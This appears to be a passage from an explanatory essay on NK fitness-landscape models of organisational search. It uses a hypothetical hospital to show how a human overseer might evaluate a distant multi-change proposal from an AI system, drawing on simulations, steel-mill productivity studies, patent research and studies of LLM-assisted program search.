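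Selecting among candidates can in principle greatly improve the odds of a long jump. Krug and Jain studied a searcher that examines every configuration at distance one, then every configuration at distance two, and so on, always moving to the best it has seen. On an uncorrelated landscape with 100 two-way choices, extending the search from distance nine to distance ten brings an improvement almost nine times out of ten. Distance alone doesn't stop this searcher, even though nearby results don't help predict distant ones. But it has to know the exact performance of every configuration, and there are about 17 trillion at distance ten. An AI system that scores configurations with a model can examine far more of them than an organisation could try, but it benefits only to the extent that its scores are right.

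The AI system's record on earlier distant proposals could show whether it does better than chance. Suppose an organisation at the 99th percentile, where only 1 per cent of configurations are better than its own, has tried twenty such proposals and two were improvements. Random proposals would produce two or more improvements less than 2 per cent of the time, so the AI system very probably does better than chance. But eighteen of the twenty still failed. Where good configurations are this rare, ten times the chance rate of success is still only 10 per cent.

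## How far from current practice is it worth searching, and in which direction?

Random long jumps succeed less often as an organisation improves, but most proposals are neither random nor as distant as possible. An organisation can change three choices or thirty, and decide which ones. *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 1998) treats distance as an economic decision. Distant trials have more variable results, which helps a firm that can reject the bad ones, but they cost more.

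### The best distance

In this model, a firm follows a production recipe of N operations, such as moving materials by conveyor belt or by forklift. Performance follows the NK formula, with e in place of K. The firm chooses a distance d, the number of operations to change, and tries a new recipe at that distance. It adopts the new recipe if it performs better and otherwise keeps the old one. Each trial costs α × d, so changing ten operations costs ten times as much as changing one.

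*Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), a patent application by the same three authors, includes simulations of the model with N = 100 and e = 1, 5 or 11. They started from recipes performing near 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, sampled 5,000 variants at every distance from 1 to 100, and then found which distance would give the best result if the firm tried about six variants and kept the best. From 0.50, the best distance was about 50 changes at e = 1, about 5 at e = 5, and fewer at e = 11. From 0.35 it was best to search far away, and from 0.70 it was best to search only in the immediate neighbourhood.

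The starting points are further apart than they look, because with 100 operations the standard deviation of performance is only 0.029. A start of 0.70 is about seven standard deviations above average, and 0.35 is about five below. Small differences in starting performance also affect how far to search. By the formulas below, a firm at exactly 0.50 never loses by going further, whereas a firm at 0.53 does best at a distance of about 5 when e = 5.

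To calculate the best distance without simulations, Kauffman and colleagues measure performance in standard deviations from the average of all configurations. Suppose current performance is z and each change multiplies the correlation with current performance by ρ. Performance at distance d then has a normal distribution with mean m = zρ^d and standard deviation s = √(1 − ρ^(2d)). Greater distance pulls the mean back towards the average and widens the spread. If we count a rejected trial as zero, the expected improvement is:

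(m − z) · Φ((m − z)/s) + s · φ((m − z)/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

To include costs, Kauffman and colleagues give each distance a reservation price, the level of performance at which the firm would be indifferent between running a trial at that distance and keeping what it has. The firm should search at the distance with the highest reservation price and stop once its performance exceeds every reservation price.

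The table applies the method to a worked example with ρ = 0.9, the correlation after one change when N = 50 and K = 4. The figures do not come from Kauffman and colleagues. The last column assumes that a trial costs 0.02 per change.

| Current performance (standard deviations from average) | Expected gain at distance 1 | At distance 5 | Very far away | Best distance after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
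| −1 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 3 |
| +1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 |

Before costs, an average firm gains more than twice as much from a very distant trial as from a single change. A firm two standard deviations above average gains almost nothing from a very distant trial. For the average firm, the reservation price is 0.57 at distance 1, 0.67 at distance 3 and 0.63 at distance 5, so the firm should change three operations at a time.

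These gains exist only because the firm can go back to its old recipe. If it had to keep whatever it tried, the expected change would be m − z. For an average firm that is zero at any distance, but for the firm at +2 it is a loss of 0.20 at distance 1, 0.82 at distance 5 and 2.00 very far away. The overseer of a high-performing organisation should therefore be wary of a distant proposal without good evidence for it beforehand or a way to reverse it. An AI system may make distant proposals much cheaper to devise, but retraining staff for a trial still costs more when more of their work changes.

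In *Landscapes*, Lobo and Macready (1999) showed that the standard economic model of search, in which every trial is an independent draw, is a limiting case of the landscape model. The hospital is in this limiting case because its K is at the maximum. Before the overseer considers the AI system's reasons, every untried configuration offers the same expected gain over the present 0.60, about 0.03, again counting rejected trials as zero. If each change in a trial took 0.01 off that gain, trying two changes together would be worthwhile, but trying all three would not quite be. The hospital would therefore start with the pairs, which all fail in both worlds. To justify going straight to 111, the overseer needs a reason to favour that configuration in particular.

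### Changing choices that belong together

The number of changes is a crude measure of how much a proposal disrupts. With N = 20 and K = 4, five changes picked at random leave 19 per cent of the contributions intact on average. If the choices form a circle and each contribution depends on its own choice and the next four, five adjacent changes affect nine contributions and leave eleven, or 55 per cent, intact. Ten adjacent changes leave 30 per cent intact, compared with 2 per cent for ten random ones. Completely redesigning one department may therefore be more predictable than making the same number of changes across the organisation.

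Changes of this kind can also help a search leave a local peak. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (Trujillo, Banse and Beslon, 2021) added a mutation called an inversion to the NK model. An inversion reverses the order of a stretch of the string and flips every setting in it. The simulations used N = 50 and accepted only improvements. With K = 20 and single changes alone, all 100 searches stopped within 1,000 steps. When one mutation in ten was an inversion, some searches were still improving tens of thousands of steps later, and some reached a performance between 0.68 and 0.73, which none had reached before.

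One search stalled after 66 steps. An inversion at step 789 and a single change at step 899 each brought an improvement, but nothing else helped until an inversion at step 28,735. That inversion led to a quick series of successful single changes, about as many as at the start. This matches the last of Kauffman and Levin's three phases, in which a long jump makes small steps useful again.

Inversions were less useful when K was high, because a search that left one peak soon stopped at another. When each choice interacted with its neighbours on the string, searches that used only inversions generally ended higher than searches that used only single changes. But when the interactions were random, single changes did better for K below about 25. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that inversions work better with neighbouring interactions because inversions are also local. To use this result, an organisation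 would have to know which of its choices depend on one another.

### Holding to a preferred direction

An organisation may have a general idea of where better configurations lie, even if nearby results do not support it. Winter, Cattani and Dorsch, in *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, simulated firms that give such an idea some weight. They used a landscape that resembles real terrain, on a 64 by 64 grid, instead of the NK model. A firm scores each of the eight points around it on the gain in height, with weight 1 − v, and on how closely the step follows the firm's preferred direction, with weight v. The firm moves to the point with the best score, even if that point is lower than its current one.

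The firms start near one corner, at height zero. The high ground tends to be near the middle, and the highest point is typically about 100. The table gives the average height after 500 periods for firms that headed roughly towards the middle. On the tilted landscapes, Winter and colleagues raised the ground on the far side, which made the firms' direction more rewarding.

| Landscape | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
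|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged | 64 | 87 | 21 |
| Smooth | 96 | 94 | 9 |
| Rugged, tilted | 84 | 94 | 73 |
| Smooth, tilted | 101 | 91 | 73 |

On rugged landscapes, firms that gave the direction little weight stopped on low peaks, while firms that gave it a lot of weight went over the high peaks and down the other side. Equal weighting (v = 0.5) did best because the low peaks had gentle slopes and the high ones had steep slopes. A firm with this weighting accepts a small loss to continue in its preferred direction but stops at a steep drop. On a smooth hill, no drop is steep enough to be a clear warning, so even a moderately committed firm can go past the top.

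The experiment's design favours commitment because the preferred direction was always roughly right. On rugged landscapes, firms whose average direction was 22.5 degrees off still did best with an equal weighting, reaching 81 compared with 62 for v = 0.2. But Winter and colleagues did not test firms heading the wrong way. If an AI system keeps recommending changes in one direction despite disappointing results, its persistence is useful only if the direction has some independent support, such as a simplified model of the problem.

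### How much temporary loss to accept

A firm that keeps searching in one direction despite poor results must decide how far to let performance fall. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, studied this in an NK model where agents compare themselves with their peers. Each agent has an aspiration level, at which it stops searching, and a survival point, below which it will not go. With an aspiration level of 0.75 and a survival point of 0.25, an agent searches until it is in the top quarter of the population and rejects any change that would put it in the bottom quarter.

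Agents change one choice at a time and know how each change will perform. If a change would satisfy an agent, it makes that change. If none would, it picks at random among the changes that keep it above its survival point, including those that lower its performance. It can therefore leave a local peak and move through mediocre configurations until it finds a way up.

In the long run, average performance depended almost entirely on the survival point. When all agents had a very low survival point and an aspiration level of at least about 0.4, the whole population found the highest peaks, even with strong interactions, though it took a long time. Agents that aimed for the top but would accept little loss on the way did worst. Zeijen and colleagues illustrate this with the maker of the BlackBerry, which responded to the iPhone with an app store and a clickable screen but was reluctant to give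 up its physical keyboard.

Competition changed the result in another simulation, where agents had one of nine combinations of the two levels. Five of the 90 agents left in each period, and poor performers were more likely to leave. The moderate combination of 0.75 and 0.25 survived best, because very tolerant agents often disappeared before their search improved their performance. When only one agent left in each period, the agents with the lowest levels, 0.51 and 0.01, eventually dominated. How much loss an organisation should tolerate therefore depends on how long it can survive performing badly.

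The hospital can reach 111 in three single steps. The route with the smallest losses goes through morning admission (0.55) and then pooled theatre time (0.48), so a hospital that refuses to fall below 0.50 cannot take it. Tolerating larger losses would let the hospital reach the proposal, but would not help it predict whether the last step leads to 0.90 or 0.20.

### Copying others when local search is exhausted

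Other organisations can also suggest a direction. In the simulation in *From Individual to Social Imitation*, a firm at a local peak can copy part of what the best of ten visible peers does, or it can take a small bundle of choices from a catalogue of combinations that recur among the ten best firms in the population, which is updated every round.

Firms that adopted a bundle from the catalogue without checking it did no better than firms that copied a peer. Firms did better when they worked out how each of five bundles would perform alongside their existing choices and adopted the best one only if it was an improvement. With 96 choices and the strongest interactions tested, this raised the best performance in the population by 0.028 compared with copying a peer, nearly doubling the benefit of imitation over searching alone.

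Evaluating pieces of a single peer's configuration produced about the same gain as evaluating bundles from the catalogue, at least when interactions were strongest and there were no more than 64 choices. But a single peer offered only about three distinct candidates, compared with 27 to 41 from the catalogue. Across all levels of interaction, firms that evaluated candidates from peers did best in 31 per cent of cases with 32 choices and in 6 to 8 per cent with 48 or more. A good catalogue also needs information about failures, because a practice that all the best firms share may have nothing to do with their success, and the way to find out is to compare firms that have it with firms that don't.

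An AI system that has learned from accounts of many hospitals may draw on something like this catalogue, although the simulation does not model AI systems. If so, the overseer should ask how the proposed arrangement fits the hospital's other methods, since success elsewhere does not show that it will fit here. It would also help to know whether the accounts include hospitals where the arrangement failed.

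### Search in unknown territory

In Kauffman and colleagues' model, the firm knows how quickly correlation falls with distance and remembers only its current performance. Some economists have instead modelled searchers who use the results of all earlier trials. In *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander, 2011), agents observe what earlier agents chose and how it turned out. The outcomes of neighbouring options form a Brownian path, a line that wanders randomly up and down.

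On such a path, uncertainty grows with the square root of the distance from the last option tried, so the standard deviation is twice as large four steps beyond that option as one step beyond it. Midway between two tried options that are four steps apart, the standard deviation is only as large as one step beyond the last option, because results are known on both sides. Trying something between two known options is therefore less uncertain than going the same distance beyond them.

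A Brownian path also has no fixed average to return to, so apart from any overall trend, the expected outcome of an option beyond the last one tried is the same as the last outcome, however far away the new option is. On an NK landscape, by contrast, distant configurations are mediocre on average, so a firm that performs well should stay close to its current configuration. An overseer who follows that advice assumes that the organisation's distant alternatives are also mediocre on average.

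How far to search also depends on attitudes to risk. In Kauffman and colleagues' model, the firm cares only about its average gain, so it searches farther away when it is performing poorly. Callander and Matouschek (2019), in *The Risk of Failure*, modelled agents who dislike risk and found a "performance trap", in which agents that perform badly choose not to experiment and so never learn how to improve. A struggling hospital might therefore have the most to gain from a trial far from its current practice and be the least willing to run one.

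Malladi (2025), in *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*, models search without probabilities. The options lie on a line from 0 to 1, and their quality is also between 0 and 1. The searcher knows only that quality changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the simplest version, the searcher wants to minimize the worst-case sum of search costs and regret. Regret is the difference in quality between the best option and the best one found.

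Malladi proved that the searcher should plan a full set of trials as if the plan could not change, run one, and make a new plan if the result is a surprise. The worst case is that every trial turns out exactly as good as the best option so far, because a bad result would show that nearby options are poor too, and a good one would itself be a gain.

Suppose the searcher has tried both ends of the line, found a quality of 0.5 at each, and loses 0.05 per trial. If L is 0.4, nothing between the ends can be better than 0.7. One trial in the middle is worthwhile because it halves the possible regret from 0.2 to 0.1. If L is 1.6, the best plan is three evenly spaced trials. But if L is 8, even seven trials could miss an option of quality 1. With eight, the searcher would lose 0.40 and only reduce the possible regret from 0.50 to 0.44, so it is better to stop immediately. As the landscape becomes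 more complex, the number of worthwhile trials therefore rises at first and then drops to zero.

Malladi also compares this searcher with a short-sighted one like Callander's, who thinks only about the next result. The forward-looking searcher usually stays closer to earlier discoveries, because trials there reveal more about the remaining options, but is more willing to try extreme options. This points to a weakness in Kauffman and colleagues' rule, which they took from the economist Martin Weitzman. He assumed that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, but on a correlated landscape a failed trial is also evidence against similar configurations.

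Malladi's searcher worries about missing a good option and can always return to the best one found. The hospital's overseer also worries that a bad configuration may be hard to leave.

### How people choose a distance

People adjust their search distance roughly as these models suggest, but they respond to recent results. In *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (2014), Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher gave laboratory participants tasks of varying complexity based on the NK model. Participants searched close to their best solution so far after a success, and gradually further away after failures. Complexity affected this behaviour only by changing how often they succeeded or failed. A later experiment, *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks* (2021), examined together how people decide whether to keep searching and how far to search.

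In the 2014 experiment, participants also explored too much, because they gave up on local improvements too early. A few failures are weak evidence that no local improvements remain. Suppose three of an organisation's 20 possible single changes would improve performance. If it tries five of the 20 at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that all five will fail. An overseer who receives a distant proposal should therefore check how many nearby options the organisation has tried, which in the hospital's case is all three.

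## Are real problems as rugged as the simulations assume?

Researchers choose K in a simulation, but for a real organisation they have to infer how strongly its choices interact by comparing the results of different combinations. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from American steel mills.

### Work practices in steel mills

Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, studied production lines that all do the same job, unrolling coils of steel sheet, finishing the steel and rolling it up again. They measured productivity by uptime, the percentage of scheduled time that a line actually runs. They visited the mills, interviewed managers and workers, and sorted the lines' work practices into four systems. The table gives estimates from Ichniowski and Shaw (1995), *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, which use 2,190 monthly records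 of 36 lines and allow for differences in machinery, age, maintenance and the quality of the incoming steel.

| System | Main practices | Uptime compared with System 4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Traditional: narrow jobs, strict rules, close supervision | – |
| 3 | Regular communication with workers, and teams with little participation | +2.4 |
| 2 | Also regular training and high participation in teams | +3.6 |
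| 1 | Also careful hiring, incentive pay, job rotation and employment security | +6.2 |

Practices adopted in isolation had no effect on productivity. One likely reason is that workers hesitate to suggest improvements that could put them out of work, so problem-solving teams work better when workers have job security. A mill that tried each practice separately could have rejected them all and missed a gain that Ichniowski and Shaw put at about $173,000 a month for one production line.

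The mill results are good evidence that practices interact, but weaker evidence of ruggedness. In the hospital, every partial version of the proposal performs worse than current practice. In the mills, adopting a single practice didn't raise uptime but apparently didn't lower it either, and the two intermediate systems did better than the traditional one. A line could therefore have moved from System 4 to System 1 in stages, with higher uptime at each stage.

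The estimate for System 1, the complete system, is also the least certain. Some lines switched to System 2 or 3 during the study, and comparing those lines before and after gave almost the same gains as in the table. No line switched to System 1, so the 6.2 points come entirely from comparing different lines, and the lines with System 1 may have been better in other ways. The study therefore has no example of a line going from none of the practices to all of them, which is the closest equivalent to the hospital's proposal.

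Ichniowski and Shaw mention Levinthal's local peaks as one reason many lines kept their old practices. But they also found that change was expensive, because workers and supervisors had spent years learning skills that suited the old system. Looking back in *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009), they note that the only older lines with the innovative practices were ones that had shut down and restarted under new owners. An organisation may therefore keep its old practices because changing them is expensive, even if it could improve through gradual changes.

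The same review describes a study of 34 minimills, which melt scrap steel and cast it into bars. Problem-solving teams did raise productivity in these mills, mostly on lines that made complex products. All the lines with the most complex products adopted teams, compared with 23 per cent of those with the simplest. So a trial of one practice could be informative in one part of the steel industry and misleading in another.

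### Patents

Patents allow a broader but less direct test. Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, treated each invention as a combination of technologies. They assumed that technologies are interdependent if earlier inventors had seldom managed to combine them with others, and they measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Usefulness was highest at an intermediate level of interdependence. This resembles Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, where local search did best with a little interaction and much worse with a lot. *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, using 1.93 million patents, found that firms' profitability also rose and then fell as interdependence increased.

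However, technologies may rarely appear together either because they are hard to combine or because nobody has had a reason to try. Researchers also disagree about how inventors search. As Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, Fleming and Sorenson concluded that inventors rely less on local search than the NK model assumes, while Martin Ganco, who also used patent data, found that the model with local search describes innovation well.

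### Programs written by language models

In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a search in which an AI system makes the proposals. A language model writes programs, the researchers' software scores them, and the model produces new versions of selected programs, up to 2,000 in a run. There is no natural way to count the differences between two programs, so the researchers treated programs as neighbours if the model had produced one from the other.

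They concluded that the landscapes are rugged, especially for packing and routing problems. They based this on plots of the programs and their scores, and did not count local peaks. The tasks differed considerably. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80 per cent of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98 per cent were far from the best, and small changes to a formula often had large effects. When the task was to drive a simulated car up a hill, programs did either well or badly, with almost nothing in between. (The range runs from the best program to the worst, so a few terrible programs can make the rest look good.)

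Liu and colleagues compared six models, but only on the travelling-salesman problem. Programs written by DeepSeek-Chat were linked to 2.2 others on average, and those written by Qwen-Turbo to 4.8. They interpret few links as broad exploration and many as local refinement. But the links record which programs came from which, not how well the programs perform, so they are evidence of each model's style of search and only weak evidence about ruggedness. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo, are also much weaker than those of 2026.

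Later work suggests that parts of these landscapes are fairly smooth. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that, on mathematical tasks, adjusting the numerical settings of a single program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the run's best result. In those cases, the search had already found a good design that needed only ordinary tuning.

### Real interactions have structure

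*Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* (Rahmandad, 2019) replaces the NK model's random contributions with a random effect for each single change, pair, group of three and so on, then adds up the effects that apply to each configuration. With 14 choices and every possible interaction included, these landscapes averaged 27 peaks, compared with 1,092 for NK landscapes of the same size with K at its maximum.

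The number of peaks also depends on which choices interact. Rahmandad reproduces earlier results for NK landscapes with N = 12 and K = 2, where the average number of peaks ranged from 3.4 to 133 depending on the pattern of interaction. The average was lowest when all the contributions depended on the same few choices. With two such choices, there are four possible settings, and each leaves the other ten choices with a single best arrangement, so there can be at most four peaks. The average was highest when a few contributions depended on almost all the choices.

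A problem with many peaks can still be easy if it is modular, meaning that it splits into independent parts. Suppose 20 binary choices form ten separate pairs, and that in each pair 00 and 11 both perform better than 01 and 10. There are 1,024 local peaks, because each pair can settle at either 00 or 11. But an overseer could find the best configuration with ten comparisons, by testing 00 against 11 in each pair.

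Interactions may also be mostly favourable. Changes are complementary if making one never reduces the benefit of another, as may be true of the steel mills' practices. When all changes were complementary, Rahmandad rarely found more than two peaks.

If the hospital's overseer knew that the changes were all complementary, she could rule out World B. Adding mobile nurses to pooled theatre time lowers performance by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.40. If the changes were complementary, adding mobile nurses would lower performance by no more than that when morning admission was also in place. Pooled theatre time with morning admission (101) performs at 0.48, so the whole proposal would perform at 0.38 or better, well above World B's 0.20. But the hospital's changes are not all complementary. Mobile nurses alone lower performance by 0.15 and morning admission alone lowers it by 0.05, while together they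 lower it by 0.25. An AI system that defended its proposal by claiming that the changes all reinforce one another would be wrong about this pair, even in World A.

### Ruggedness depends on the searcher's moves

The example of ten pairs has 1,024 peaks for a searcher who changes one choice at a time, but only one for a searcher who can change both choices in a pair at once. Vuculescu and colleagues argue more generally that ruggedness depends on how people search as well as on the problem. Their example is a puzzle of eight choices that has 16 local peaks for single changes. The landscape became much smoother when they used a set of moves based on how people had solved the puzzle, which included changing whole blocks of choices. Experiments also suggest that people change about two and a half choices at a time on average, so the usual assumption of single changes describes them poorly.

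A proposal can therefore be close to current practice under one description and far from it under another. If the hospital's managers thought of 111 as one familiar package called "day surgery", they could move to it in a single step. The proposal would be easier to consider, but they still wouldn't know whether it performs at 0.90 or 0.20.

Vuculescu and colleagues also criticise using K/N, the ratio of interactions to choices, to measure difficulty. The ratio does not show whether a landscape has flat stretches, where changes make no difference, or whether it is deceptive, meaning that improvements lead away from the best configuration. Flat stretches can help a searcher leave a poor position without a loss. For example, a steel mill might do this by adding practices one by one until enough are in place to work together.

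World A is deceptive. Excluding the proposal itself, the correlation between a configuration's performance and its distance from the proposal is +0.83, so configurations tend to perform worse the closer they are to the proposal, which is the best one. In World B, the same seven results point towards 000, which is the best configuration there. The overseer would already have to know the best configuration to tell whether the trend is deceptive.

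### A single peak can still be out of reach

Counting peaks can also make a problem look too easy. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that on some landscapes evolution cannot reach even a local peak in any reasonable time. The route can be too long even if improvements are always available.

*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a fitness landscape with 20 genes and only one peak. A search that always takes the best available step needs 2,046 steps to reach the peak from the starting point. The number of steps is 2^(n+1) − 2, where n is half the number of genes, so with 40 genes the search would take more than two million. A simulated population of 200 organisms soon reached the peak of a smooth landscape. On the difficult one, its fitness had risen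 after 3,000 rounds, but it was still very different from the best type.

Kaznatcheev had already proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) that in some NK landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is this long. Even when K is only 2, no evolutionary process can find a local peak efficiently on every landscape, if a standard assumption in computer science holds. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) extends the result about long paths to sparse networks of interactions that resemble a chain.

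These are worst cases, constructed by mathematicians to be difficult. Climbs on fully random landscapes are short, and Kaznatcheev considers it an open question how common hard landscapes are in nature. Even so, an overseer should not take continued gains from small changes as a sign that an organisation is close to its best. By contrast, the model of drug resistance in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, like the *E. coli* gene mentioned earlier, can have many peaks, yet a series of improvements leads from the original organism to every one of them.

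### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All these models start from a complete list of choices and settings. Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, object that no such list exists for an economy, because people keep finding uses for things that nobody could have stated in advance. Kauffman often gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop open a door or do many other things, depending on the situation. Graphics cards are another example. Demand for video games made them cheap, and researchers later used them to train neural networks (Telescopic Turnip, *The computational complexity of progress*). A list of their possible uses in the 1990s would probably not have included that one.

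The objection matters for distance because distance counts differences between two entries on a fixed list. Suppose the hospital described morning admission as five choices instead of one (blood tests, fasting instructions, transport, beds and paperwork). The same proposal would then be at distance 7 rather than 3. If a proposal introduces a role or service that nobody had considered, current practice has no setting for it. Percentiles have the same problem, since nobody can say what share of configurations is better than current practice without knowing which configurations exist.

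An overseer can still compare a proposal with current practice without listing everything the hospital could ever do. They only need to identify what the proposal changes and what those changes affect. The objection weakens precise claims about distance or the odds of a random jump more than it weakens the advice to look for interactions.

### What an overseer can check

The overseer can first map the dependencies by asking staff, for each change, which other methods it needs in order to succeed and which it would disturb. *Choice Interactions and Business Strategy* (2008) distinguishes choices that influence many others, choices that depend on others, and autonomous choices. An autonomous change can have its own trial, but an influential one could alter the results of many other trials. Braha and Bar-Yam (2007) describe how product developers have to repeat tasks when related tasks produce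 new information, so records of rework in past projects can also reveal dependencies that people forget to mention.

The map may show that the proposal splits into independent parts. If the AI system had also proposed new billing software that affects nothing else, the hospital could judge it separately. Splitting makes even a large proposal much easier to evaluate. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, but two independent groups of five have only 32 each.

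The hospital's three changes cannot be split into separate problems, because the number of free beds each morning depends on which operations are scheduled, where the nurses are and when patients arrive. The map therefore shows how a three-way interaction could arise, but not whether it would help or do harm.

The overseer can then test a few pairs for interaction. The interaction between mobile nurses and morning admission is −0.05, but the overseer would have to estimate it from four results (000, 010, 001 and 011). If their errors are independent, the estimate's standard deviation is twice that of each result. With the monthly variation of 0.06 assumed earlier, nine months of data for each configuration would give a standard deviation of 0.04, which is too large to distinguish −0.05 from zero. Even with three years for each, it would be 0.02. Pair tests are therefore practical when interactions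 are large or results arrive quickly, but failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that there is none.

Even with perfectly accurate tests of all three pairs, the hospital's overseer could not tell whether World A or World B is real, because the two worlds differ only when all three changes are in place.

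## Can a simplified model of the problem judge a distant proposal?

Since trials of single changes and pairs cannot settle the question, the overseer might use a model of the hospital. Any model is simpler than the hospital, so its value depends on what it leaves out and whether it is accurate for configurations that nobody has run.

### Searching with a crude map

Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated organisations that consult a simplified map of the landscape before they try anything. *Toward Formal Representations of Search*, a review of such models, describes the design. Performance follows the NK model, but the map shows only N₁ of the N choices. Each point on the map stands for all 2^(N − N₁) configurations that share its settings, and its value is their average performance. A map that shows five of 20 choices has 32 points, each covering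 32,768 configurations.

The organisation picks a peak on the map and adopts the settings shown there. It keeps its existing practice for every choice not on the map, then improves those choices by local search while leaving the mapped ones fixed.

Suppose the hospital's map shows only theatre time. In World A, the four configurations that start with 0 average 0.49 and the four that start with 1 average 0.57, so pooled theatre time looks better on the map. With theatre time pooled, a local search that always takes the best single change ends at 111 from three of the four possible starting points. From the fourth, 100, it stays at 100. The hospital would start there because it would keep its present arrangements for nurses and admission.

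The table shows what happens in World A with each possible map of one or two choices. An x marks a choice that the map leaves out.

| Choices on the map | Best region | Average of the region | Hospital moves to | Local search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre time | 1xx | 0.57 | 100 | 100 (0.50) |
| Nurses | x0x | 0.53 | 000 | 000 (0.60) |
| Admission | xx1 | 0.57 | 001 | 001 (0.55) |
| Theatre time and nurses | 11x | 0.65 | 110 | 111 (0.90) |
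| Theatre time and admission | 1x1 | 0.69 | 101 | 111 (0.90) |
| Nurses and admission | x11 | 0.63 | 011 | 111 (0.90) |

The hospital reaches the proposal with every two-choice map but with none of the one-choice maps, two of which leave it worse off than before. In World B, the best region on all six maps contains 000, and the hospital keeps its current practice.

The maps of two choices therefore give the right answer in both worlds, but only because their averages already include the performance of 111. In World B, for example, 111 alone makes the average for pooled theatre time 0.40 instead of 0.57. The map of theatre time favours pooling only if 111 performs above 0.57. To draw the map, the overseer would have to know nearly everything it is supposed to show. Gavetti and Levinthal could give their organisations correct averages because the computer held the whole landscape.

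Gavetti and Levinthal found that crude maps with correct averages were a powerful guide to the first steps of a search and usefully limited the direction of later trial and error. When the simulation removed poor performers, organisations that combined a map with local search came to dominate the population. The advantage was clearest on rugged landscapes, where organisations without a map got stuck on local peaks.

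The NK formula shows that a map containing only a few of the choices can still be of some help, but that it helps less as each contribution depends on more choices. When a contribution depends on choices that are not on the map, the map loses information by averaging over their settings. At K = 0, a map of five choices out of 20 captures 25 per cent of the variance in performance between configurations. At K = 4 it captures 6 per cent on average, or 13 per cent if the choices form a circle, as in the earlier example, and the five are adjacent. At K = 19 it captures almost nothing, because each region averages thousands of unrelated values and the averages are nearly identical.

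With K = 4, moving to the best of the 32 regions raises expected performance only from 0.50 to about 0.53. This helps an organisation that has not yet chosen a starting point. An organisation already performing at 0.70 would probably do worse at first, and would gain only if local search later raised its performance above 0.70.

### The cost of changing the map

An organisation can also change which choices its map shows, to draw attention to aspects of the problem that the old map ignored. Gavetti and Levinthal found that this can be an important way of adapting. It can help especially when the landscape has changed, since the new map may point to better regions. But the organisation may lose what it learned by trial and error with the old map.

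Suppose the hospital has reached 111 in World A, and a new director arrives with a map that shows only nurses, where fixed nurses average 0.533 and mobile nurses 0.525. The director therefore sends the nurses back to their own wards, and performance falls from 0.90 to 0.48. If the nurses stay there, the best single change is to give the surgeons back their fixed days, which raises performance to 0.55. The next is to return to evening admission, which raises it to 0.60. The hospital is now back at 000, even though the director's map had correct averages and every step after the first was an improvement.

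The choice of map can also depend on who makes it. *Toward Formal Representations of Search* describes a 2005 model by Gavetti in which a firm enters a second line of business. Its managers explore by local search, then adopt whichever map in their memory best fits the results. Managers higher in the hierarchy found it harder to pick a suitable map, particularly when the two businesses faced different problems, and they tended to favour maps that fitted the old business. An AI system that has learned mostly from records of a hospital's current methods might similarly favour maps that fit those methods, though the simulation does not cover that case.

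### Improving the map or using it

In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulation, no map is systematically better than another of the same size. In *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, Csaszar and Levinthal (2016) gave managers better and worse maps to choose from and asked how much time managers should spend looking for a good one.

Their maps leave out measures of performance rather than choices. A car's design, for example, determines its safety, speed and several other qualities, and each quality has its own NK landscape. Profit is a weighted sum of the qualities. The most important has weight w, the next w², the next w³ and so on, with w between 0 and 1. The manager's map includes only some of the qualities. In each period, the manager tries either changing one choice in the design or replacing one quality on the map with another, and keeps the change if the design then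 looks better on the map. The manager learns the design's real performance only when the search is over.

Csaszar and Levinthal ran each scenario 50,000 times. In a typical scenario, managers who spent 90 per cent of their effort on the design did better than managers who divided it equally in searches shorter than about 30 periods. In longer searches, an equal division was better. A manager who spends eight of ten periods on safety and then decides that speed matters more has almost no time left to redesign the car, which will probably be neither safe nor fast.

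With 100 periods, managers did best by working on both the map and the design, with more effort on the map when interactions were stronger. A design stuck at a local peak on one map is often not stuck on another, so a new map can have the same effect as a long jump. Managers who worked only on the map were worse at finding out which qualities mattered than managers who did both, because they judged every map by the same design.

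When w was 0.5, managers did best with a map that included an intermediate number of qualities. The four most important of the nine qualities then carry 94 per cent of the total weight, and the rest mainly add local peaks where the search can get stuck. When w was 1, all the qualities mattered equally and managers did best with a complete map. The best map changed from partial to complete at a w of about 0.7.

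These results favour using the existing model when an overseer has little time. An overseer with more time has reason to check whether the model leaves out something important, such as infections in a hospital model that counts only operations and costs. An AI system could run hundreds of periods of such a search in seconds, so lack of time gives it less reason than a manager to keep its first model.

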